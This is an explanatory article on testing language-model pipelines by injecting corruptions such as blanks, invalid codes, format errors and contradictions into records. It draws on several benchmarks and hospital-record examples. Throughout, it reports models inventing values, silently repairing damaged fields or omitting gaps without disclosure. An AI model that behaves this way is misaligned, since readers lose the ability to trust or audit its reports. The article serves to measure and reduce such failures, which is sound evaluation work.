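# Testing language-model pipelines with corrupted records

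## What the tests check and what counts as an invented fact

A corrupted-record test checks how a system built on a language model behaves when the data it reads is damaged. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The pipeline is the chain of steps around the model, in which software fetches the data, places it in the model's instructions and passes the output to a person or another program. In many pipelines the data consists of records. A record is a structured entry, such as a table row or a completed form, made up of named fields.

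Real records contain errors that can cause harm when the data is used. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about damaged tables, gives the example of a health record with a resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute, caused by a typing mistake or a faulty sensor. If nobody catches the error, it can set off false alarms or lead to a wrong diagnosis.

The tester starts with a clean record and a task, which is either a question with a known answer or an instruction to write a text. The tester then corrupts a copy of the record, which means damaging it on purpose, for instance by removing a value or making two fields contradict each other. The model performs the task on both versions, and the tester compares the outputs. The clean run is necessary because a wrong answer on the corrupted version means little if the model also gets the clean one wrong. For this reason,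 *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for data analysis over spreadsheets and similar files, measures robustness only on questions that a model answered correctly on the unaltered table.

### One record with the weight removed

This made-up record describes a single hospital stay.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sex code | F |
| Ward code | C2 |
| Weight | 68 kg |
| Admission date | 4 March 2026 |
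| Discharge date | 9 March 2026 |
| Length of stay | 5 days |

The two dates and the length of stay depend on each other, so anyone who loses one of the three can work it out from the other two. Nothing else in the record fixes the weight. Suppose the tester blanks the weight and asks for a short summary of the stay. The model might produce any of these:

- "Five-day stay, 4 to 9 March 2026. Weight missing from the record."
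- "Five-day stay, 4 to 9 March 2026."
- "Five-day stay, 4 to 9 March 2026. Weight 72 kg."
- "Five-day stay, 4 to 9 March 2026. Weight missing from the record; my estimate is 72 kg."

An invented fact is a statement of fact in the output that the supplied data does not support. The summary that simply gives 72 kg contains one. So would a summary that gave the correct figure, 68 kg, by luck, because the damaged record supports neither number. The summary that reports the gap contains none.

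The labelled estimate is a borderline case. If the label makes clear that the 72 kg figure comes from the model, then on a strict reading it is not an invention, because it is not presented as the patient's weight. "Estimated weight: 72 kg" is not clear enough, because hospital staff sometimes estimate a patient's weight and a reader would take the line for an entry in the record. Even a clear label leaves an unsupported number in the output, and another program may copy the number without the label. Shi and colleagues give half credit to a response that recognises the problem but still offers a speculative answer. They give full credit to an abstention, which is a refusal or a request for clarification that names what is missing or in conflict. The operator of a pipeline that calculates drug doses would have good reason to give no credit to a speculative answer.

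Omission is harder to classify. The summary without a weight contains no invented fact, but it is not an abstention either, because it doesn't show that the weight is missing. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. If the instruction asked for the weight, the model has failed to answer. If it asked only for a summary, the tester can compare the output with the clean run. A model that mentions the weight when the field is full but drops it when the field is blank has reacted to the gap without disclosing it. If the model leaves the weight out both times, the comparison provides no evidence about how it handles gaps.

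*Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of this kind, involving models that write the opening sentence of a biography from the fact box of a Wikipedia article. The box for a man named Frank Lino contained his date and place of birth and the caption "FBI surveillance photo", but no occupation. A standard model of the time described him as an American criminal defense attorney. The researchers' own system, designed to avoid words without support in the source, ended the sentence at "is an American". This is clearly more faithful, but a reader still cannot tell that the occupation was absent from the box.

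Scoring the answer and the disclosure separately is one way around the difficulty. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) does this for tables with missing values, giving one mark for a correct answer and another for explicitly acknowledging that data is missing. A model can then earn the accuracy mark but not the disclosure mark for the same response.

### Agreement with the record and truth about the patient

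Researchers often call unsupported output a hallucination, and they use the word in two senses. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written summaries with expert annotations, separates text that world knowledge does not support from text that departs from its input. In its example, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odorless is true but still a hallucination in the second sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) draws the same line with the words factuality and faithfulness. Faithfulness means that the output agrees with the supplied data, whether or not the data is true.

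If a record is correct, a statement that agrees with it is also correct, so the two standards rarely give different results on a clean record. They can differ on a corrupted one. For example, if the tester changes the weight from 68 kg to 680 kg instead of blanking it, a statement that the weight is 680 kg agrees with the record but is false.

| Output | Agrees with the damaged record | True of the patient |
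|---|---|---|
| "Weight 680 kg" | Yes | No |
| "Weight 68 kg" | No | Yes |
| "Weight 75 kg" | No | No |
| "The weight field reads 680 kg, which is probably an error" | Yes | Yes |

The bare "68 kg" is a silent repair, an undisclosed replacement of a damaged value, whether right or wrong. The model presumably assumed that somebody typed an extra zero, which is reasonable and happens to be correct. But a reader sees only a normal weight and has no reason to check it. "75 kg" looks just as normal, and only the tester, who has the clean copy, can tell which weight is correct.

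Such a repair turned up in an experiment by Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They gave models short structured statements about Czech and Slovak subjects, some true, some with the names and dates swapped for others of the same type, and some fictional. They told the models to use only the input and to keep every value exactly. One altered statement dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is the correct year but unfaithful to the input. That may be the better result for an encyclopedia, but it is worse for an audit of the database because it hides the errors the auditor is looking for. Kochelka and colleagues found little sign of a general problem, however, as altered statements lowered the average faithfulness score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

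### Contradictions and additions

An older division sorts hallucinations by their relation to the input. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a hallucination intrinsic when a summary misrepresents material in the document, and extrinsic when it adds information that a reader could not infer from the document. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucinations more precisely as those that contradict the source, and extrinsic ones as those that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. In one of their examples, a record gives only a hotel's name and its moderate price range. Putting the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination, while placing it in San Diego is extrinsic because the record doesn't give a location.

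A tester has to apply these labels to a record and an output together. In the hospital stay example, the output "Weight 68 kg" is faithful to the clean record, an addition when the weight field is blank, and a contradiction when the field reads 680 kg.

Researchers still disagree about whether true additions count as invented facts. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus in their field, and they themselves accepted additions that background knowledge supports. That position is risky because, in their own data, trained annotators who read summaries of 500 BBC articles judged more than 90% of the added material to be wrong. The summaries came from 2020 systems, so the figure is no guide to current models. Bao and colleagues later created one label for "benign" hallucinations, which the passage doesn't support but which are true and acceptable to a reader, and another for "questionable"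 cases. On a measure where 1 is perfect, agreement between their expert annotators was 0.68 when they chose only between acceptable and unwanted text, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option.

Research on generating text from structured data has mostly taken the strict view, and Ji and colleagues describe its tolerance for hallucination as very low. The training examples have not always met that standard. The human-written sentence about Frank Lino, which served as the reference answer, names his crime family and calls him an informant, which are both true but not in the box. Tian and colleagues suspected that such examples encourage a model to write things its source does not support, but noted that hallucination also occurs with cleaned examples.

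The strict standard is more practical for corrupted records because a tester can compare a sentence with six fields, but not with everything known about the world. A private patient's weight is also not general knowledge, so a model has no legitimate source for a weight that isn't in the record.

### What the method takes from fault injection and data cleaning

Engineers have long tested computers by breaking them on purpose, a practice called fault injection. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes the usual setup. An injector takes known faults from a library and places them in a system while it works through a set of tasks. A monitor tracks the effects, so engineers learn which faults the system detects and whether it recovers from them. In a corrupted-record test, the library is a list of corruptions, the tasks are questions or writing assignments,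 and a scoring procedure replaces the monitor. The main advantage of both methods is that the tester knows exactly what is broken and where.

These tests share the limits of fault injection. Hsueh and colleagues warned that fault injection is suitable only for studying emulated faults and cannot supply figures such as the mean time between failures. Similarly, a test with blanked weights can show what a model does when the weight is blank, but not how often hospital records lack a weight. Hsueh and colleagues also described a comparison at the Technical University of Vienna of three ways to disturb the same computer: radiation, electromagnetic fields and altered signals at the pins of a chip. The three produced different types of error and exercised different detection mechanisms. A good result on blank fields is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles contradictory dates. Artificial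 faults may also differ from real ones. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016), a survey of the field, counts realism among the aims that have shaped its methods.

A conventional program often stops with an error message when it meets a malformed date, but a language model can carry on and produce a fluent sentence. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) concludes that current models strongly tend to treat tables as well formed, and that a warning in the prompt only partly helps.

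The method takes its idea of a correct response to damage from data cleaning. Gu and colleagues prepare a clean, a damaged and a recovered version of each table. To make the recovered version, they either overwrite the damaged cell, as when height and weight give a missing body mass index, or drop the row. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) say that a row should be corrected if the table reliably supports every correction it needs, and otherwise excluded. For example, in a table of hospital stays, a blank length of stay can be filled in from the admission and discharge dates, but a row with a blank weight is left out of any calculation of average weight.

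Zhang and colleagues also call a cell critical for a question if it is wrong and could change the answer. The blank weight is critical for a question about average weight, but not for one about how long the patient stayed.

Cleaning rules are conventions, so testers can choose different ones. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* computes its reference answers as if missing values were 0. This gives the same total as leaving those values out, but it can give a different average. Unless the task states the rule, a model can lose marks for a sensible choice that differs from the tester's.

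### Three designs

The evidence comes from three designs, which differ in what remains after the damage.

In some experiments the correct answer can still be recovered. For example, the tester removes the length of stay but leaves both dates in place, then asks how long the patient stayed. The answer is still 5 days. *RADAR* works this way and takes its reference answers from the recovered table. Scoring is simple because there is one right result. But a wrong number does not show whether the model overlooked the damage, noticed it and handled it badly, or made something up. A model that gives the right number may also have repaired the record without saying so.

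In other experiments, the tester removes the discharge date as well as the length of stay and asks the same question, so the records no longer support any answer. Any length of stay that the model states as fact is then invented, and the correct response is to abstain. The tester has to make sure that the answer can't be recovered another way, such as from a discharge date left in a second file. Shi and colleagues use both automatic checks and human experts for this. They also include altered tables whose questions can still be answered. Without these, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

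The remaining design asks for free text, such as a summary of the stay. This is closest to how many pipelines use records, and it allows omissions and silent repairs to appear. No single output is right, so somebody must compare each statement with the record. Kochelka and colleagues collected 11,388 texts from each of nine models. They annotated 648 texts by hand and used another language model to score the full set.

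## The kinds of corruption and what each one tests

A tester can introduce four main kinds of corruption into a record: missing values, invalid categories (codes that the field does not allow), format errors (values written in a form that breaks the field's convention) and logical inconsistencies (values that contradict each other).

People who check health data often use a coarser division. *Applying an Electronic Health Records Data Quality Framework Across Service Sectors* describes a framework by Kahn and colleagues with three dimensions: completeness, plausibility and conformance. Conformance means that values follow the field's prescribed structure or the definitions in a data dictionary. Invalid categories and format errors are both conformance failures, but a tester has to distinguish them because they destroy different amounts of information. A reader can still get the weight from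 "68 kilograms" in a field that should read "68 kg", but may learn nothing about the ward from a code that is not on the hospital's list.

### Missing values

A value is missing when a field should have one but doesn't. Some zeros and blanks are correct. For example, a length of stay of 0 days is a real value if the patient goes home on the day of arrival. Shi and colleagues tell the model that builds their test cases not to treat a legitimate zero, an empty result or a search with no matching record as missing data. The Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project (HCUP, 2020), which compiles US hospital data, has separate classes for missing data, data unavailable from the source and data that does not apply. A blank pregnancy field, for example, is missing data only if the field applies to the patient.

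The simplest case is a blank cell, such as the empty weight field in the hospital-stay record. The label remains, so the gap is visible, and the model should report it instead of filling in a typical adult weight.

If the tester removes a whole field and its label, nothing marks the gap, so the model has to detect that the question depends on a missing field. Shi and colleagues create this situation by deleting a column or by rewording the question so that it needs a related field the table never had. They reject the case if an obvious equivalent field remains. The likely error is to substitute a related field. For example, if the question is what a stay cost the hospital, a model might give the amount the hospital charged, which is in a neighbouring column.

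A missing row may leave no trace. Suppose twelve patients stayed on ward C2, and the tester deletes one patient's row and asks how many there were. A model that answers eleven is wrong about the ward but agrees with the data, so it has invented nothing. A fair test must leave some sign of the deletion, such as a heading that gives the total as twelve. The same applies to a missing file. Shi and colleagues remove a file only if the question, the file names or the structure of the package shows that the answer needs it. If the folder holds admissions for January and March and the question asks for the first quarter, the model can detect that February is missing, so a two-month total presented as the quarter's figure is unsupported.

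Gaps can also come late in a calculation. In one design, Shi and colleagues use tasks with at least three dependent steps and remove evidence that only a middle or later step needs. In a hospital version, the model might have to select the March admissions, find the longest stay among them and give that patient's weight. It can complete the first two steps, but the weight is blank. This tests whether the model keeps checking its evidence after producing some valid results.

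Placeholders are entries that stand in for missing values. Some systems do not accept an empty field, so staff enter 9999 or -1. Gu and colleagues put such entries under "bad values", together with the word TEST and the spreadsheet error #REF!. If three patients' weights are recorded as 68, 72 and 9999 kg, a model that reads all three as weights will report an average of about 3,380 kg, when the average of the known weights is 70 kg. The model has mistaken a placeholder for a measurement, though its arithmetic is right and it has not made up a number. Whether an entry is a placeholder depends on context, since -1 is a valid outdoor temperature. "N/A" is also ambiguous because it can mean "not available" or "not applicable".

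If a patient's record has no weight and nothing else in the model's input bears on it, a weight in the output is about the most direct evidence of fabrication these tests can provide. The tester should still check the text that reached the model, because software earlier in the pipeline may have turned the blank into a zero. If so, the fault is in that software.

### Invalid categories

An invalid category is a value outside the list of codes a field allows. Suppose the hospital's wards are A1, A2, B1, C1, C2 and C3, and the tester changes the patient's ward code from C2 to C9. The model should report that C9 is not on the list and leave the ward undetermined. HCUP's *Description of Data Elements* (2005) applies a similar rule to the admission-day code. If the code supplied is not a number from 1 to 7, HCUP sets the field to "invalid" and does not choose a neighbouring day.

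A model might instead replace C9 with the nearest valid code. That is an invention even if the guess is right, because C1, C2 and C3 are all one character away from C9 and the record gives no reason to prefer one of them. Similar codes also need not have similar meanings. C1 could be intensive care and C2 maternity. The replacement also hides the error from later checks, which would have caught C9 but will accept C1.

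Other evidence can justify replacing a corrupted value. HCUP calculates the weekday of admission from the admission date and uses the supplied code only when the date is missing or invalid. If the hospital-stay record had a weekday field with the impossible code 8, a model could still derive the correct value from the admission date, because 4 March 2026 was a Wednesday.

A retired code is one that used to be on the list. If a hospital closed ward K1 in 2024, the code K1 is correct for a stay in 2023 but wrong for one in 2026. If the hospital's documentation maps K1 to C2, the model can make that change and mention it. If K1's patients moved to several wards, no single replacement exists. With public code lists, such as those for diagnoses, a model may also have seen an older edition during training and treat a retired code as current.

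Misspelt codes can sometimes be repaired. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* swaps characters that look alike, as a scanner might, and turns "Scotland" into "5cot1and" in a table of golf results. A reader can restore the name because no other country's name is close to it. Short codes are harder to repair. "CZ" probably stands for C2, since Z resembles 2 and no other ward on the list fits as well, but this assumes that the error came from confusing similar characters. The model should state the repair so that someone can check it.

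The tester should also include valid codes that the model is unlikely to have seen before. Suppose the hospital opens a ward called ZQ and adds it to the list. A model that reports ZQ as an error has raised a false alarm, and a model that changes it to a familiar code has damaged a correct record.

Unless the prompt includes the list of valid wards, neither the model nor a human reader can tell whether C9 is a mistake or a new ward, so a failure to object to C9 proves very little. If the list is included, the same failure shows that the model did not apply a rule it was given.

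### Format errors

A format error is a value written in a form that departs from the field's convention. Many such values are merely unusual, such as "22 lbs", "22 pounds" and "weight = 22", which Gu and colleagues give as variants of one value. In the hospital-stay record, a weight of "68 kilograms" or "149.9 lb" would still be clear to a careful reader. The model should read the value, convert it if necessary and continue. It fails the test if it refuses to answer because of "lb" or if it reads 149.9 as kilograms.

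Shi and colleagues treat an exact unit conversion as harmless if the tester also updates the unit label. If the tester converts a weight from kilograms to pounds but leaves the old label, the record may read "149.9 kg". That value is wrong, but no one could tell from the field alone, because the format is correct and some adults do weigh 149.9 kg.

Other values are ambiguous, meaning they have more than one reasonable reading. The date 04/03/26 is 4 March if the day comes first and 3 April if the month does. In the hospital-stay record, the rest of the data can resolve this. If the discharge date still reads "9 March 2026", the admission cannot have been in April. If the tester rewrites both dates, as 04/03/26 and 09/03/26, the day-first reading gives a stay of 5 days and the month-first reading gives 153, so the recorded length of stay shows which reading is correct. If the tester also removes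 the length of stay, both readings are possible, although a five-month stay is less common.

A written specification also removes the ambiguity. *Reusing routine electronic health record data for nationwide COVID-19 surveillance* describes a set of specifications for data from nursing homes, in which a date variable might have to follow the form dd-mm-yy. A model given that specification should read 04-03-26 as 4 March. If it has neither the specification nor other evidence, it should give both readings or ask. A model that invents an answer typically writes out a full date, such as "3 April 2026". This looks more certain than the original entry, which readers of the summary never see.

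Decimal separators can also be ambiguous. The tabular-distortion experiments change 1,234.56 into 1.234,56, the format used in much of continental Europe. The number is clear when both marks are present, but a hospital bill of "1.234" could be more than a thousand or a little over one, and the model would have to check other bills to tell which convention applies.

Stray and look-alike characters tend to be visible. If the length of stay reads "S days", the admission and discharge dates show that S should be 5. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* mentions stains on scanned documents, which text-recognition software can misread as an asterisk inside a number. A stray decimal point is more dangerous because it leaves a well-formed number. It turns 68 kg into 6.8 kg, and the only clue is that no adult weighs so little.

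A wrong answer after a format error is weak evidence that the model invented it. The model may have misread the entry or converted it incorrectly, or other software may have caused the error. Shi and colleagues reject an altered spreadsheet if the text "01" has become the number 1, since the leading zero may be part of a code. Asking the model to copy the field exactly before interpreting it helps distinguish a reading error from a conversion error.

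### Logical inconsistencies

In a logical inconsistency, each value is acceptable alone, but the values cannot all be true together. The conflict may lie within one row, as when the tester changes the length of stay from 5 to 8 days but leaves the admission and discharge dates alone. Gu and colleagues use end times before start times, and body mass indexes that do not match the height and weight beside them. HCUP checks, among other things, that a hysterectomy record has the sex code for female.

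Other conflicts appear only when the reader compares rows. Two rows for the same hospital stay might give the weight as 68 kg and 86 kg. In one of the designs by Gu and colleagues, a runner's rank does not match the finishing times in the table. A model that checks each row separately will miss these conflicts.

The remaining kind of conflict is with knowledge about the world. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* uses blood pressure readings in which the systolic value, the peak during a heartbeat, is lower than the diastolic value, the minimum between beats. It also uses a weight given in cubic centimetres. Some rules based on such knowledge have exceptions. For example, HCUP expects maternal diagnoses at ages between 10 and 55, but a record outside that range is suspicious, not necessarily wrong.

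The tester has to make sure the contradiction is real. Two weights for one patient may be measurements from different days. Shi and colleagues exclude repeated measurements and ordinary multiple transactions, and count a conflict only if no source, version or priority rule resolves it. If the second row carries the note "corrected on 6 March", it is reasonable for the model to use the later weight.

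Sometimes the surrounding data shows which value is wrong. In a table of long-distance races used by Gu and colleagues, one runner started at 08:00 and ran for 25 hours, 31 minutes and 15 seconds. He must have finished at 09:31:15 the next morning, but the altered table gives 21:31:15. The task is to count the runners who finished between midnight and noon, so the error removes him from the count. Moving his start to 20:00 would also make the numbers agree, but the other runners in that race started at 08:00. The duration appears in two fields, but one could have been converted from the other, so their agreement may be weaker support than it seems.

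When the surrounding data doesn't identify the error, the model should report the conflict and give both values. A common mistake is to choose one. If the model reports only "Weight 86 kg", the mistake is hard to catch automatically, because a program that searches the records for 86 will find it, even though the data as a whole doesn't establish that weight. A model might also clearly invent something, such as an average of 77 kg, which appears in neither row, or an event that explains the difference, such as rapid weight gain, which nobody recorded.

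When a model picks one of two conflicting values, its answer alone does not show whether it detected the other. If recognising the conflict takes medical knowledge, the model may have missed it because it lacked that knowledge. A discharge dated before the admission is therefore a better test of how well a model checks records than conflicting blood pressure readings are. Every test should still include conflicts, because Shi and colleagues found that models recognised them far less often than missing inputs.

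### Outliers and shifted columns

An outlier is an extreme value. Gu and colleagues treat outliers as a separate type, giving the example of a $10,000 fare for a short taxi ride. Such a fare doesn't break the field's rules and may not contradict anything else in the row. It conflicts only with what people know about taxi fares, so outliers overlap with logical inconsistencies that take world knowledge to detect.

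A reader can correct some outliers exactly by using other fields in the same row. In Gu and colleagues' altered table of film couples, the age difference between Gene Kelly and Leslie Caron is 105 years. The row also gives their birth years, 1912 and 1931, so the correct difference is 19. A reader cannot correct an absurd weight in the hospital-stay record this way, because no other field depends on it.

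Extreme values can also be true. A few patients do weigh 220 kg, and a model that discards the weight as a mistake may remove the most important fact in the record. A fair test therefore uses impossible values or accepts a query about the value as a correct response. Other errors leave no sign. If the tester changes the weight from 68 to 86 kg in a single row, a model that reports 86 kg has not made a mistake.

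In a shifted column, every value can be correct but in the wrong position. Suppose the weight column of a ward table slips down by one row. The first patient now has no weight, each later patient has the weight of the patient above, and one weight is left over at the bottom. A model that detects only the blank at the top will treat the damage as one missing value, although every weight is misplaced.

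A sideways shift can look like several separate errors. If the values in the hospital-stay record move one field to the right, the sex code is blank, the ward code is F and the weight is C2. A reader who checks the fields one by one will find a missing value, an invalid category and a malformed weight, but moving the values back one field repairs all three.

*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* also splits and merges records. In one table, half of the entry for the darts player Adrian Lewis falls onto the next line, so the two halves look like separate records with gaps. In another, the two top-ranked airports share a row, with their ranks run together as "12" and both passenger totals in one cell. The questions can still be answered, so the model should rebuild the rows before it calculates anything. With patient records, a model that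 fails to do this may assign one patient's weight to another. Because this error comes from misreading the layout, it is weak evidence about whether the model makes up facts when it has none.

### What the remaining data can settle

A corruption is recoverable if the remaining data, or a stated rule, still determines one correct answer, and unrecoverable otherwise. Damage to the same field, such as the discharge date of the hospital stay, can be either.

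Suppose the tester blanks the discharge date and asks when the patient went home. If the record still shows admission on 4 March and a stay of 5 days, the model should answer 9 March and preferably add that it calculated the date. If the tester also deletes the length of stay, nothing in the record shows when the stay ended, so the model should abstain.

Now suppose the length of stay is restored, but the discharge date reads 1 March, three days before the admission. The record could be repaired by changing the discharge to 9 March or the admission to 24 February. Both repairs match the length of stay, so the model should report the conflict.

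| Admission | Discharge | Length of stay | When did the patient go home? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Blank | 5 days | 9 March | Give the date and say how it was derived |
| 4 March | Blank | Blank | Unknown | Abstain |
| 4 March | 1 March | 5 days | 1 March or 9 March | Report the conflict |

The admission date plus the length of stay equals the discharge date, so a blank entry can be calculated from the other two. A wrong entry makes the equation fail without showing which entry is wrong. Suppose the admission date is 4 March, the stay is 5 days and the discharge date reads 8 March. If only one entry is wrong, there are three possible repairs: a discharge on 9 March, an admission on 3 March or a stay of 4 days. If the discharge date read 1 March, only the two dates could be repaired, because a stay cannot last minus 3 days. In either case, a discharge letter dated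 9 March would show that the discharge date is the wrong entry.

Even the easy repair depends on how the hospital counts days. Some hospitals might count the day of admission as the first day, so a five-day stay from 4 March would end on 8 March. The model needs a stated rule or other complete records from which it can infer the rule.

Whether a corrupted cell matters depends as much on the question as on the damage. Zhang and colleagues count a cell as critical if it affects the answer through filtering or comparison, not only through calculation. For a question about the average weight on ward C2, a wrong ward code is critical because the code determines which patients' weights are averaged. A wrong discharge date is not critical and should not stop the model from answering.

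Whether the correct answer can be recovered also depends on the question. In the record with the discharge date of 1 March, both repairs leave the length of stay at 5 days. Assuming only one entry is wrong, a model can therefore determine how long the patient stayed but not when she went home.

An organisation can also settle a conflict by rule. If the discharge comes before the admission, HCUP's quality-control procedures keep the discharge date, mark the admission date and length of stay as inconsistent, and preserve the original length of stay in a separate field. In the hospital-stay record, this rule would keep 1 March, the discharge date that the tester corrupted. The rule lets a tester predict the correct response, but that response may not be true of the patient. A tester who puts such a rule in the instructions should mark the model on whether it follows the rule.

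Recovery can be partial. If a discharge date is impossible, such as 30 February 2026, HCUP keeps the quarter and the year. A model with no other evidence could do the same and place the discharge in the first quarter of 2026. This is more useful than refusing to answer and more accurate than guessing 28 February.

For these reasons, the type of corruption does not determine the correct response. Gu and colleagues expect the model to repair the value or drop the row. In one part of their benchmark, excluding formatting errors, 102 test cases require the model to derive or replace a value and 105 require it to drop rows. The instructions require models that work without running code to finish with their most reasonable answer. Shi and colleagues also blank cells, but only where no reliable answer remains, and they expect the model to abstain. A model that declines to answer whenever a critical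 cell is blank would therefore fail in the first benchmark and succeed in the second.

Whether a model should drop a row depends on the task. When calculating an average weight, it can reasonably drop patients with no recorded weight, provided that it says how many it left out. The result is the average for patients with a recorded weight, which may differ from the average for the whole ward if, for instance, staff could not weigh the sickest. A count of patients should still include those rows, because a person without a recorded weight was still on the ward. If the question is about one patient, dropping that patient's row leaves no data to answer it with. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* describes discarding inconsistent entries as one of the failures in its tests, where every answer is recoverable.

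### How the benchmarks divide the same ground

Each benchmark has its own set of perturbation operators, which are rules or programs that each apply one type of corruption or one harmless change. The table groups these operators under the four types and the two border cases.

| Type | Gu and colleagues (RADAR) | Shi and colleagues (TrustDABench) | *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* |
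|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Missing data; placeholders among the "bad values" | Missing field, data or file; evidence missing at a later step | None |
| Invalid category | "Bad values" such as TEST in a field of codes | None | Look-alike characters, when they fall in a category name |
| Format error | Inconsistent formatting | Unit conversion and value re-encoding, both harmless | Look-alike and stray characters; swapped decimal separators; footnote markers |
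| Logical inconsistency | Inconsistent logic | Conflicting evidence | Label mismatch |
| Outlier | Outliers | None | None |
| Damaged layout or labels | None | Missing structural context; two different columns with the same header | Vertical and horizontal shifts; merged and split content |

Some placements are matters of judgment. Shi and colleagues class duplicate headers as a conflict, for example, because two columns have the same name. If the hospital's table had two columns called "Date", one for admission and one for discharge, each date would be correct but a reader could not tell which was which. That problem is closer to a damaged label than to a contradiction between facts. The table omits the benchmark's ten other harmless operators, such as reordering rows, renaming headers or adding irrelevant columns, because they do not damage the data.

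The benchmarks also contain very different numbers of each type of corruption. Of the 1,205 unanswerable cases that Shi and colleagues built, 831 involve a missing field, value, record or file, and 148 involve conflicting values for the same fact. In the tabular-distortion set, 265 of the 506 cases are structural, and most of those have shifted, merged or split content. An overall score on either set therefore depends on its mix of corruption types.

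Invalid categories receive the least attention. None of the three benchmarks has an operator that enters a code from outside a closed list. Gu and colleagues come closest with their bad values, but that group mixes codes with placeholders and spreadsheet errors, so readers cannot tell from its score how a model handles an unknown ward code. All three benchmarks also lack categories for retired codes and unfamiliar valid codes, so a hospital that wants to test its pipeline on them will have to write those cases itself.

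## How corruptions are generated, injected and checked

After choosing a type of damage, a tester has to apply it in a way that others can repeat, and the correct response must be known. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose clean records and a task with a known answer. Gu and colleagues asked 12 data science experts to find public tables with at least 500 rows and 20 columns, and the experts often had to clean these by hand first.
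2. Find the fields the task depends on. For the average weight on ward C2, these are the weight and the ward code. Also list any field that could restore or contradict them.
3. Pick an operator, such as one that blanks a cell or swaps two values.
4. Apply it at a set rate with a fixed random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed picks the same cells every time.
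5. Store the clean table, the damaged table and a recovered table, which shows the data after correct handling. Log the old and new value of every changed cell.
6. Write down the expected response before any model sees the data.
7. Verify that the change took place and that it affects the task.

In pseudocode:

```
set_random_seed(17)

for table, question in clean_tasks:
    fields = fields_used_by(question)
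    damaged, recovered = operator(table, fields, rate)

    if recovered exists:
        expected = answer(question, recovered)
    else:
        expected = "abstain"

    if damaged == table:
        reject("nothing changed")
    else if answer(question, damaged) == expected:
        reject("damage does not affect the answer")
    else:
        save(table, damaged, recovered, expected, change_log)
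```

Here `answer` is an ordinary program that performs the calculation without looking for damage. A crash on the damaged table counts as a different result. For a harmless change, such as a new row order, the tester reverses the last check, because the answer must stay the same. For an unrecoverable corruption, that check always passes because the program never abstains, so the tester needs a different one, such as the blind re-solving described below.

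### Why the damaged table must give a different answer

Gu and colleagues describe this scheme with two functions. An answer function *f* takes a question *Q* and a table *T* and computes the answer. A perturbation function *g* takes the clean table and the question and produces two tables, the damaged one and the recovered one:

*g*(*T*, *Q*) = (*T*<sub>damaged</sub>, *T*<sub>recovered</sub>)

The correct answer is *f*(*Q*, *T*<sub>recovered</sub>), computed from the question and the recovered table. The operator must ensure that *f*(*Q*, *T*<sub>damaged</sub>), computed from the damaged table, is wrong or undefined. The model receives only the question and the damaged table, and it passes if it gives the correct answer.

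Suppose four patients on ward C2 weigh 60, 70, 80 and 90 kg. The question asks for the average of the known weights, and the operator replaces 80 with the placeholder -1.

| Version | Weights (kg) | Average (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 75.0 |
| Damaged | 60, 70, -1, 90 | 54.75 |
| Recovered | 60, 70, 90 | 73.3 |

A model that reads -1 as a weight calculates an average of 54.75. The expected answer is 73.3, the average of the other three weights, because the missing 80 can't be recovered from the rest of the damaged table. If it could be recovered from another field, the expected answer would be 75, the true average for all four patients.

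If the operator blanks the cell instead, a spreadsheet's average function skips it and still returns 73.3. A model that failed to detect the gap would get full marks, so the test would not measure how it handles missing weights. The tester could ask for the number of patients included in the average, or score whether the model reports the gap.

The damage must also affect records that the question uses. If the question asks for the average weight of patients over 65 kg, replacing a patient's weight of 60 kg with -1 doesn't change the answer, because the calculation excludes that patient either way. Gu and colleagues therefore write each operator for a particular question. For a question about taxi rides longer than 6 miles, for instance, the operator has to damage the records of some of those rides.

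Writing these programs takes a lot of expert work, but they are reusable. An operator that finds its target by field name and value can run on a table of 50 rows or 500, and so can the answer function. Gu and colleagues generated 2,980 cases from 53 tasks and 260 hand-written operators, varying the table size while keeping the question the same.

### What an error rate means

A 10% corruption rate can refer to rows or to cells, and the resulting tables can be very different. Gu and colleagues change at least one row or cell and at most 10% of rows. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) damages 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells in ten clean datasets, producing 30 damaged ones. If each record has six fields, randomly damaging 10% of cells would affect about 47% of records, and damaging 30% would affect about 88%.

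Damaging cells at random has another drawback when the task is a question about one record. If the answer depends on a single cell and the operator damages 10% of cells, that cell is still correct in about nine tables out of ten. A model could fail every time that cell was damaged and still score around 90%. The procedure therefore begins with the fields the task depends on. The tester can also damage other cells to check that irrelevant errors don't stop the model from answering, but should report those results separately.

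A fixed seed makes a test repeatable, but the cells selected with it may be unusually easy or hard. Running the same operator with several seeds shows how much the score depends on the seed.

### Rules, constraints and learned errors

The operators can come from hand-written rules, a generator that works backwards from a database's rules, or a language model that imitates real mistakes.

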